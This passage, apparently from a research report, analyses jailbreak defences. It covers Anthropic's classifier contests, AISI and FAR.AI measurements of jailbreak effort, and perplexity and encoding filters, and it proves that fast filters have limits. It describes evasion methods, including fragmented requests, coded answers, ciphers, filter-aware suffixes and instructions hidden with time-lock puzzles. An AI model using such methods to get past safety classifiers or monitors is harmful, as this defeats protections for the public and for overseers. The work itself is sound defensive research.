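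Refusal training made little difference to these queries, perhaps because participants had already worded them to avoid refusals. The two classifiers cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers.

### A prototype that refused too much

The prototype would have been unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A filter this strict will block many harmless prompts, including some that only resemble an attack. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how well a practical system would have held up.

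Rankings of model safety have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones of the same type. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would rank first.

Anthropic soon reduced the refusals by expanding the list of permitted subjects, adjusting the thresholds and training on more varied data. A new version that covered chemical weapons increased refusals on Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for chemistry questions. The new version also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

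Sharma and colleagues tested the new version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of its training data. The success rate was 86% with refusal training alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, which largely excluded paraphrases that had lost the original question. The prompts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could adapt to the new classifiers might have done better.

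### Fragmented requests and coded answers

Disguise proved more useful against a later pair of input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes two kinds of obfuscated attack that got past them. One splits a request into fragments and scatters them through a longer, harmless text, so the input classifier may find nothing to block. The other gets the model to answer in coded wording that looks harmless to an output classifier without access to the prompt.

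These attacks reduced the quality of the answers. The team tested two of them, both of which combined fragments with disguised answers, on Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. Claude's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Random guessing would score about 25%.

The two attacks reduced the model's accuracy by 56% and 34% of its normal level, which is the jailbreak tax defined earlier. The difference concerns Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Newer models may also lose less accuracy, as the earlier comparison of Claude models found.

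The shift from paraphrase to disguise may be partly due to how strictly Anthropic set the classifiers. The 2025 prototype refused 44% of normal traffic, while the later pair refused 0.073% and so had to let far more borderline material through. Cunningham and colleagues don't break their results down by type of attack, so it is unclear whether most successful participants used disguise.

### Exchange classifiers

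The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the conversation repeatedly as the model writes its answer. If an answer uses "snow" as code for flour, an output classifier has only the answer, but an exchange classifier also has the message that set up the code. It can also catch a request split into fragments when the model starts combining the fragments.

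Anthropic tested its classifiers in new contests with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight. The older pair of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (about 1.9 per 100,000), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (about 0.9 per 100,000).

The difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If both systems had been equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

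The time needed to find the attacks also supports this. Four of the 13 methods that beat the older system got passing answers to all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one method did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### Cheaper classifiers and probes

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it that checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which decides whether to block them. False alarms at the first stage therefore use some extra computation but don't lead directly to a refusal.

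In the final version, a linear probe of the kind described earlier replaced the small classifier. It uses numbers the model has already computed to write its answer, so it adds almost no computation. A single misleading token could trigger a false alarm, so training used the average of the probe's scores over 16 tokens.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the conversation. The system then combines the two:

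$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A higher score means harm is more likely, and zero means even odds. For example, with invented scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the combined score is −0.25, which means the conversation is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. Combining the two worked better than either alone, probably because they tended to make different mistakes.

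Anthropic ran this version on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

The table compares the four systems. The costs are relative to the older pair.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Cost | Traffic refused |
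|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older pair. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But a lower rate per query doesn't necessarily mean a system is safer, because thousands of nearly identical automated queries would also lower the rate. Participants sent about 114 queries an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which suggests that some used software to send them.

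These systems also faced harder testing outside the contest. No contestant found a method that got the third system in the table to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts took to break two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known attack, which worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89%.

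Results from two unnamed models can't establish a general trend, and the tester may be lucky or unusually skilled. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a member of the team calls time a "pretty rough metric". Still, the table of approximate times shows large differences between systems.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
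| Two developers' recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open and closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Both times in the third row are for the same model, so its general intelligence can't explain why biological requests took 30 times as long. The developer had probably put more work into defending that subject. In a separate contest, differences in models' GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

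A more capable model can be harder to guard. AISI notes that the model and an attacker might communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read. Wei and colleagues made a similar argument about filters and Base64 in 2023.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so the extra effort delays expert attackers but doesn't stop them. Davies expects attacks on well-defended subjects to become more complex, because attackers have found more sophisticated methods each time the defences improved.

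### The price of breaking current models

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, described earlier, measures effort in money. Its automated search cost less than $300 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for these models this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

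That estimate is a lower limit. The random search tried 1,000 prompt designs, and even if 3 in 1,000 possible designs were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

Timm and colleagues built the prompts from 67 techniques. Each prompt used one technique to carry the request, and could also have additions such as a persona, one change of form such as an encoding, and a follow-up message. The researchers allowed only one change of form because models often couldn't read text with several. This design made many of the prompts layered or encoded, but most of the techniques were adapted from public sources.

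In chemistry and explosives, the two subjects where the researchers discuss bare requests, every model failed to comply with almost all of them. Attackers evidently needed some technique beyond plain wording to break Grok and Gemini, though not a new one.

The leaderboard may also miss some universal jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, Timm and colleagues' automated judges rarely counted a failure as a success, but they missed 23.6% of the successes. A method that worked on 90% of requests might therefore score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which the researchers say can work particularly well against the strongest defences.

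More recent models still have weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. In November 2026, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that month, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates measure individual successes, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

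Weak safeguards can still fail almost completely. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, across subjects that included weapons and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged.

### Plain wording and disguise against strong classifiers

When safeguards are weak, plain wording can be enough to jailbreak a model. Past-tense questions worked on GPT-4o, and a few lines of ordinary text removed nearly all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. In both cases, the attacker could leave the original request mostly unchanged.

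Strong content classifiers make jailbreaking harder. They are trained to detect plain requests for forbidden information, whatever the tense or tone. An attacker who sticks to plain language may have to ask a more general question, which makes the answer less useful. Disguising the request can preserve its meaning, but the model then has to decode the prompt, disguise its answer, or both, which makes mistakes more likely.

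To measure this trade-off, Zhu and colleagues also tested their 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts and three Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers. Some complex ciphers got past them 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions by about a third. The sample of prompts is small, and the exchanges that the classifiers let through didn't necessarily contain useful answers.

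The main exception is an automated attack that AISI introduced in February 2026, which can find universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems with little loss of answer quality. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to change the question or make the answers worse. For attackers with enough skill and resources, most of the effort may go into finding the jailbreak.

### How the rules and grading affected the results

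The first contest paid for answers with half the expected detail, so participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. The grader also had trouble separating general knowledge from practical help. Both factors favored paraphrases and long answers. With a stricter grader, more participants might have tried disguising their prompts or looked for plain wording that kept the original question.

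Cunningham and colleagues report that for its last two contests, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the expected detail, and paid less for methods that worked on only a few questions. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their grading lists. These changes probably made the contests better tests of serious attacks, but they make it harder to compare the newer systems with the older ones.

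FAR.AI addressed the paraphrase problem when choosing its 360 requests. For half of them, experts checked whether someone could make the request sound harmless without changing its substance, and the team revised the requests where this was possible. The check worked less well for chemistry and explosives, where the experts disagreed more often because many procedures also have legitimate uses.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they provide, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A paraphrase that produces only general knowledge would presumably rate low on capability, however easy it is to write.

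In the first contest, Anthropic made attacks easier by describing the defences to participants and telling them which answers had passed, which a real attacker wouldn't normally know. But participants had limited time and limited money at stake, while a government or criminal group could spend much more time and money on an attack.

Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and the attacker might find some of the missing information elsewhere. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who needs only one answer,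 since a single successful paraphrase could be enough.

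## Tests of detectors that look for unusual text

Some detectors look only for unusual text and ignore its meaning, unlike Anthropic's content classifiers, which classify conversations by their subject. These detectors take little compute to run, and some catch nearly every attack of the kind they were designed to detect. Their usefulness depends on how many other attacks look ordinary and how much harmless text looks unusual.

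### Perplexity filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested whether high perplexity can be used to detect attacks. They used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts with optimized suffixes, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, while the human-written jailbreaks scored about as low as ordinary text.

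Flagging prompts by perplexity alone caused too many false alarms. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, especially very short ones and those with code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. Length helps because a suffix attack contains a whole request plus the suffix, while many of the highest-perplexity harmless prompts were only a few words long. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

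These results and many of the attacks are now outdated. Suffixes copied from one model to another now rarely work on leading models, so detecting them prevents less harm than it did in 2023.

Averaging over the whole prompt also lets ordinary text dilute strange text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared a whole-prompt filter with one that split the prompt into ten-token chunks and flagged it if any chunk scored too high. They set both thresholds just high enough to let through an entire standard set of plain harmful requests. Both filters caught nearly all the standard suffix attacks on five small models.

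The team then gave the attacker knowledge of the filter. The search for a suffix now tried to minimize

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

The first term is low when the model is likely to begin its answer cooperatively, and the second term is low when the suffix is fluent. With α at 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. Higher values of α made the attack ineffective.

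Jain and colleagues concluded that it was hard to find text that was both fluent and effective with the search programs of the time. Defenders have mostly lost that advantage, since Boreiko and colleagues later found that attacks adapted to a perplexity limit kept most of their success.

False alarms were a more lasting problem. Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues called it "untenable" to drop one harmless query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

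### A window that slides one token at a time

In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version of the windowed filter. It moves a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and uses the highest perplexity of any window. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table gives the success rates of several attacks on two older open models, before and after filtering.

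| Attack | Text | Vicuna 13B, before → after | Qwen 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | Plain | 34.0% → 34.0% | 43.4% → 42.8% |
| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 89.9% → 0.0% | 79.3% → 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Long, readable template | 89.3% → 0.0% | 61.6% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | Rewording by another model | 66.0% → 18.9% | 56.6% → 18.9% |
| LatentBreak | Short, natural wording | 74.8% → 66.7% | 87.4% → 83.7% |

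AutoDAN lost most of its successes to the filter, which is the most surprising result because it was designed to produce natural text. Its prompts look normal on average, but each apparently contains at least one odd stretch. PAIR also lost most of its successes, although another language model wrote its prompts in readable prose. The filter had almost no effect on unaltered requests and little effect on the team's own attack, which used short, natural prompts.

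The results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR probably overstate the filter's effectiveness, because nobody had adapted those attacks to evade it. When Boreiko and colleagues rebuilt the same three attacks to stay under a perplexity limit, the attacks' success rates fell by at most four percentage points. The two studies used different limits and measured perplexity differently, but adaptation probably explains much of the gap between their results.

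The threshold is also uncertain, because 0.5% of 600 prompts is only three prompts. And a filter that scores a prompt by its most unusual stretch will flag long documents more often than short ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 2,000 ten-token stretches of normal text exceeds the threshold, and that stretches are independent. The filter would then flag a 100-token question, which contains ten separate stretches, 0.5% of the time, and a 10,000-token contract, which contains 1,000, 39% of the time.

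Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, try to avoid this problem by looking for a lasting change. Their detector keeps a running total of how much more uncertain the model is about each token than it was during the developer's instructions. An isolated spike soon fades from the total, but a suffix that keeps the uncertainty high makes the total grow. This should help detect optimized suffixes that read fluently, but it is less useful against a prompt that a person wrote in the same style throughout.

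Google found the same pattern in tests of indirect prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material such as an email or web page. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. According to the paper, the filter may wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics, but it might add no computation because a model calculates token probabilities anyway.

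### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, proposed a filter that needs even less computation because it uses only a tokenizer. Their 613-character passage from the "I have a dream" speech, described earlier, averages 4.8 characters per token in plain English and 2.1 after a Caesar cipher shifts its letters. The filter flags text that falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer, so it would pass the plain passage and flag the enciphered one.

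The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each encoded in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. With four popular tokenizers, the filter distinguished plain prompts from encoded ones with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. Perplexity, measured with three small models, did not clearly separate the two groups.

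The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. Each comparison used the same plain prompts and an equal number of encoded ones. Encodings as different as binary and leetspeak had the same error rate, which suggests that almost all the errors were plain prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. If so, the filter flagged about 0.8% of the plain prompts, double the overall error rate of 0.4%, because only half of the prompts were plain. The same reasoning gives false positive rates between 0.4% and 1.2% for the four tokenizers.

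The rate in real use could be higher, because the plain prompts were all in English and came from collections of written instructions. Real users also paste in passwords, error logs, chemical formulas and web addresses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a study of filters for AI agents, pairs risky prompts with harmless ones of the same form. The harmless ones, which a filter should let through, include a request to decode a Base64 greeting, a question about why web addresses replace spaces with "%20", and a question about an order whose number mixes letters and digits.

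Ordinary Chinese and Arabic can also look encoded by this measure, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which breaks a single Chinese character into several meaningless pieces. They turn each piece back into text separately, add up the lengths of the results and divide by the length of the original. The ratio is above 1 for Chinese and Arabic and exactly 1 for text in the Latin alphabet, encoded or not.

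This prevents the false alarms by recognising the script, so the filter no longer checks whether text in that script is encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan left out encoded text in that script because they had found no solid evidence that such attacks work. Their accuracy figures also cover only fully encoded prompts. For an encoded passage inside normal text, they propose a sliding window, which would presumably bring back the problem with long documents.

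### Length as a warning sign

In Creo and colleagues' chat logs, length separated successful jailbreaks from normal conversations better than the other measures did, with a Cliff's delta of 0.20. Given one random message of each kind, someone who always picked the longer one as the jailbreak would be right (1 + 0.20)/2 = 60% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for picking at random.

A filter has a harder task, because it must classify each message on its own and let nearly all normal ones through. Suppose the lengths of normal and jailbreak messages, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width. A delta of 0.20 then puts the averages about 0.36 standard deviations apart. A filter that flagged the longest 1% of normal messages would catch about 2.5% of jailbreak messages. To catch half of them, it would have to flag 36% of normal messages. Real lengths don't follow bell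 curves exactly, but with so much overlap, length alone is unlikely to be useful at any threshold.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an excellent detector can be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are encoded attacks, and that a filter catches all 100 and has a false positive rate of 0.2%. The other 999,900 prompts would produce about 2,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are right would be

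$$\frac{100}{100 + 2{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

The table shows how this changes with the false positive rate. The filter catches every attack in every row.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 5% |
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 1.2% |
| 9% | 90,000 | 0.1% |

The 0.8% row matches the estimate for characters per token with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and the 9% row matches Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. The figure of 100 attacks per million is invented, and a service under heavy automated attack might see many more. At 10,000 per million, about 83% of the flags from a filter with a 0.2% false positive rate would be correct. Developers therefore have to measure how common encoded attacks are in their own service's traffic to know whether such a filter is worth using.

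How the system handles a flagged prompt matters just as much. In the 0.2% case, if the filter blocks flagged prompts, about 20 harmless users lose an answer for each attack stopped. If the filter sends them for a closer check instead, only 0.21% of traffic needs that check, and most users whose prompts are checked would notice nothing.

### Six defences against fluent jailbreaks

Perplexity filters are one of several defences that rely on unusual features of machine-optimized attacks, such as their fragility or their position at the end of the prompt. In August 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions* tested six defences on jailbreaks that mostly lack these features. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They produced 13,800 records, counting the different settings and a separate set of conversations.

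The table describes each defence and the assumption behind it. The last column gives the average success rate across the six models, which was 13.3% with no defence.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes about attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers | A few changed characters break them | 15.2% |
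| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a safety filter on what remains | They sit at the end, after a recognisable harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the tokens, has a model fill the gaps, and votes over seven copies | Filling the gaps removes them | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven ways and votes | A rewrite with the same meaning breaks them | 16.0% |
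| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | They are more improbable than normal text | 11.5% |
| Conversation monitor | Adds up evidence of harm after each turn | Their messages look more harmful as the conversation goes on | 42.1%, on different attacks |

Two of these defences come with mathematical guarantees about suffix attacks, and Erase-and-Check's is the simpler. If an attacker adds a suffix of up to *d* tokens to a harmful request, and the defence tries deleting every number of tokens up to *d* from the end, one of those deletions leaves the original request. The defence therefore detects the attack at least as often as its safety filter detects the original request alone. The guarantee doesn't apply to role-play prompts, which have no such suffix. In the audit, the success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

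SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, has a similar problem. A few such changes may disable a suffix that a computer tuned token by token, and in the original tests SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG suffixes to below 1%. But a story keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. Rewriting the prompt doesn't help much either, because a good rewrite preserves the meaning that makes a fluent jailbreak work.

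The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. However, the records come from only 100 prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds, so the true detection rate for similar prompts could still be as high as about 3%. The filter was also almost certain to fail because the researchers defined these jailbreaks as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range. The more informative finding is that such prompts were easy to collect and that some still worked on two models with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

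*Breaking the Assumptions* also reports that defences can make models less safe. SmoothLLM raised the jailbreak success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, perhaps because the altered characters disturbed the model's refusals. But success also rose from 0% to 5% on one model under the perplexity filter, which flagged nothing. On another model it rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check, which, as its designers describe it, can only block prompts. Neither defence could plausibly have caused those rises, so the results probably contain much random variation, and a 14-point rise in one of 30 comparisons is weak evidence that defences make models less safe.

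The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56. Self-Denoised Smoothing gave the clearest benefit of any defence, halving the attack success rate on Granite to 28%.

### The conversation monitor

The monitor looks for harmful meaning, so it isn't a complexity-keyed detector, but it shows that plain attacks can also defeat a more sophisticated approach. The researchers tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. After each turn *i*, the monitor updated a running total,

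$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i),$$

where ℓ is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than part of a normal chat, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor raised an alarm if the total reached a threshold. With invented scores of −1, 2, 2 and 3, the total would go from 0 to 2, 4 and 7, and a threshold of 5 would trigger an alarm on the fourth turn. With scores of −1, 1, −1 and 1, it would never exceed 1.

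Statisticians have proved that this rule detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the scores are positive on average once the attack begins. If every message looks polite, the scores average zero or less, and the total never builds up.

Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those (87.9%). It raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak. The paper treats these as false alarms, but the conversations seem to have been failed attacks, and some of the alarms may have stopped an attack in time. The 15.1% figure therefore doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt a harmless chat. The original monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own test but hadn't specified how to add up the evidence, so the audit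 tested one version of the idea.

The audit used no adaptive attacks. Its prompts came from public collections, and the researchers assumed that the attacker didn't know which defence was in place. A defence that fails under these conditions would presumably do no better against an attacker who had studied it. But the audit didn't measure how well these defences stop suffix attacks, which most of them target.

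### Catching every jailbreak

Alon and Kamfonas's detector can't catch every jailbreak, since their classifier missed human-written ones. A cleverer prompt filter would do better, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that fast filters can't protect every model. They showed that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

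The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of steps. The best-known kind asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Without the primes, the only known way to find the answer is to square *r*, take the remainder, and repeat *t* times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

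A toy version uses *r* = 2, *n* = 33 and *t* = 1,000,000. The slow method takes a million squarings. The creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they can use a standard theorem to replace the enormous exponent with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 16, so the answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 after division by 33, which is 31. Anyone can factor 33, but real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows how to recover them in a reasonable time.

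Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide an instruction inside a normal-looking prompt. The argument has four steps.

1. A program that imitates harmless users writes prompts by using random numbers to choose each word.
2. The attacker runs the same program, but replaces the random numbers with a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's answer. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the program writes what looks like another harmless prompt.
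3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish its numbers from random ones, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

The theorem applies to every fast prompt filter that lets harmless prompts through, whatever the filter measures. The harmful prompts have the same typical length, perplexity and characters per token as the harmless ones. They also have the same apparent subject, so a small content classifier would do no better than a perplexity filter.

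The theorem is a worst-case result, however. It shows that at least one model with this weakness can exist, and Ball and colleagues designed a theoretical one to prove it. Commercial chatbots aren't designed to reconstruct hidden random numbers and solve puzzles with them. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often real attackers would use such a method. A filter could catch 999 of every 1,000 jailbreaks that people actually send, and the theorem would still apply to it.

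Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million on the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. Encoded jailbreaks are a loose real-world parallel, since they also rely on a model being able to do work that its filter can't. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of two small content classifiers on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. One missed 34% of the prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% after encoding. The other already missed 79% in plain text, so encoding made less difference.

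The theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes as much time as the model, or a probe that uses the model's own internal states and so benefits from work the model has already done. A companion theorem covers even slow filters that check answers, but only where the harm in an answer is extremely hard to recognise. NIST has announced a separate proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, and concludes that developers need to keep monitoring and updating their defences.

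### Catching one known kind of attack

Looking for unusual text can work very well against a specific, known kind of attack. The filters described above caught more than 98% of standard suffix attacks and distinguished five common encodings from plain English with at least 99% accuracy. Few content classifiers are as good at detecting the content they target, and these filters need little or no training.

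These detectors' success depends on attackers not changing their methods. Attackers who know about a perplexity limit can search for more natural text, and those who know about a character count can stop encoding their prompts. Accuracy on known attacks therefore overstates how much a filter reduces successful attacks. For example, if a filter blocks every encoded prompt but half of the blocked users then succeed with a plain one, it has prevented only half of the harm.

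Known attacks are still worth blocking, because many attackers copy prompts without adapting them. Developers can also use the same filter on stored data. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using characters per token to find encoded text in training data, where a false alarm removes one document rather than denying a user an answer.

### A cheap first layer

Defenders have a good case for using such a filter as one layer among several. It adds almost no computation, since the system has to split each prompt into tokens anyway. It also works best on unusual text such as ciphers, which many content classifiers handle poorly. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely used content classifier, fails badly on ciphers because they turn the request into text unlike anything in its training data.

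The two kinds of filter could therefore each catch attacks that the other misses. Suppose a content classifier misses 10% of plain attacks and 80% of encoded ones (these numbers are invented). An attacker facing only this classifier would encode every request and get past it 80% of the time. If the developer adds a filter that catches all encoded text but no plain attacks, the attacker has to write plainly and gets through only 10% of the time.

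This is the defenders' best argument, and it holds even if the filter misses most jailbreaks, as long as the disguise was helping the attacker. The filter may also increase the computation an attack needs. In Boreiko and colleagues' test on Llama 2, a typical search took about 1.5 times as much computation when it had to stay under a perplexity limit, a real increase but probably not enough to deter attackers.

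The argument depends on the layers failing on different attacks. If two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of prompts, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 30% would together miss 9% if their failures were independent, but 21.6% if the correlation were 0.6. With a negative correlation, as in the example of plain and encoded attacks, they would miss less than 9%.

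*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven layers, including a windowed perplexity filter and another measure of odd tokens, against attackers who knew the defences. On Vicuna, a fluent attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A content classifier alone cut this to 3%, while neither of the two filters for unusual text made a measurable difference. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the classifier 19% of the time. All seven layers together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, so combining layers can block many harmless requests even when each layer seems to block few.

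The main attack in that test was readable from the start, so the test doesn't refute the defenders' argument. It does show that a filter for unusual text adds no protection once attackers have switched to plain language, as many already have. The criminals whose logs Cisco Talos examined used no sophisticated encoding, so a filter for encoded text would probably have caught few of them.

This kind of filter also can't do the job of the low-compute probe that screens conversations in Anthropic's system and in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe responds to signs of harm, so the system can skip the more compute-intensive check on conversations that score low. A prompt with normal perplexity may still be a plain request for a weapon, so every prompt that a perplexity filter passes still needs a content check. The filter therefore adds compute, however little, without replacing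 any of the content classifier's work.

Content classifiers have also become fast and cheap enough to weaken the argument from cost. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) compared several and found that neither their running time nor their price was prohibitive. *CT0* (2026) describes a small classifier that takes about 8 milliseconds per request. It caught 88.9% of 2,000 disguised harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of 210 harmless ones that resembled them. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

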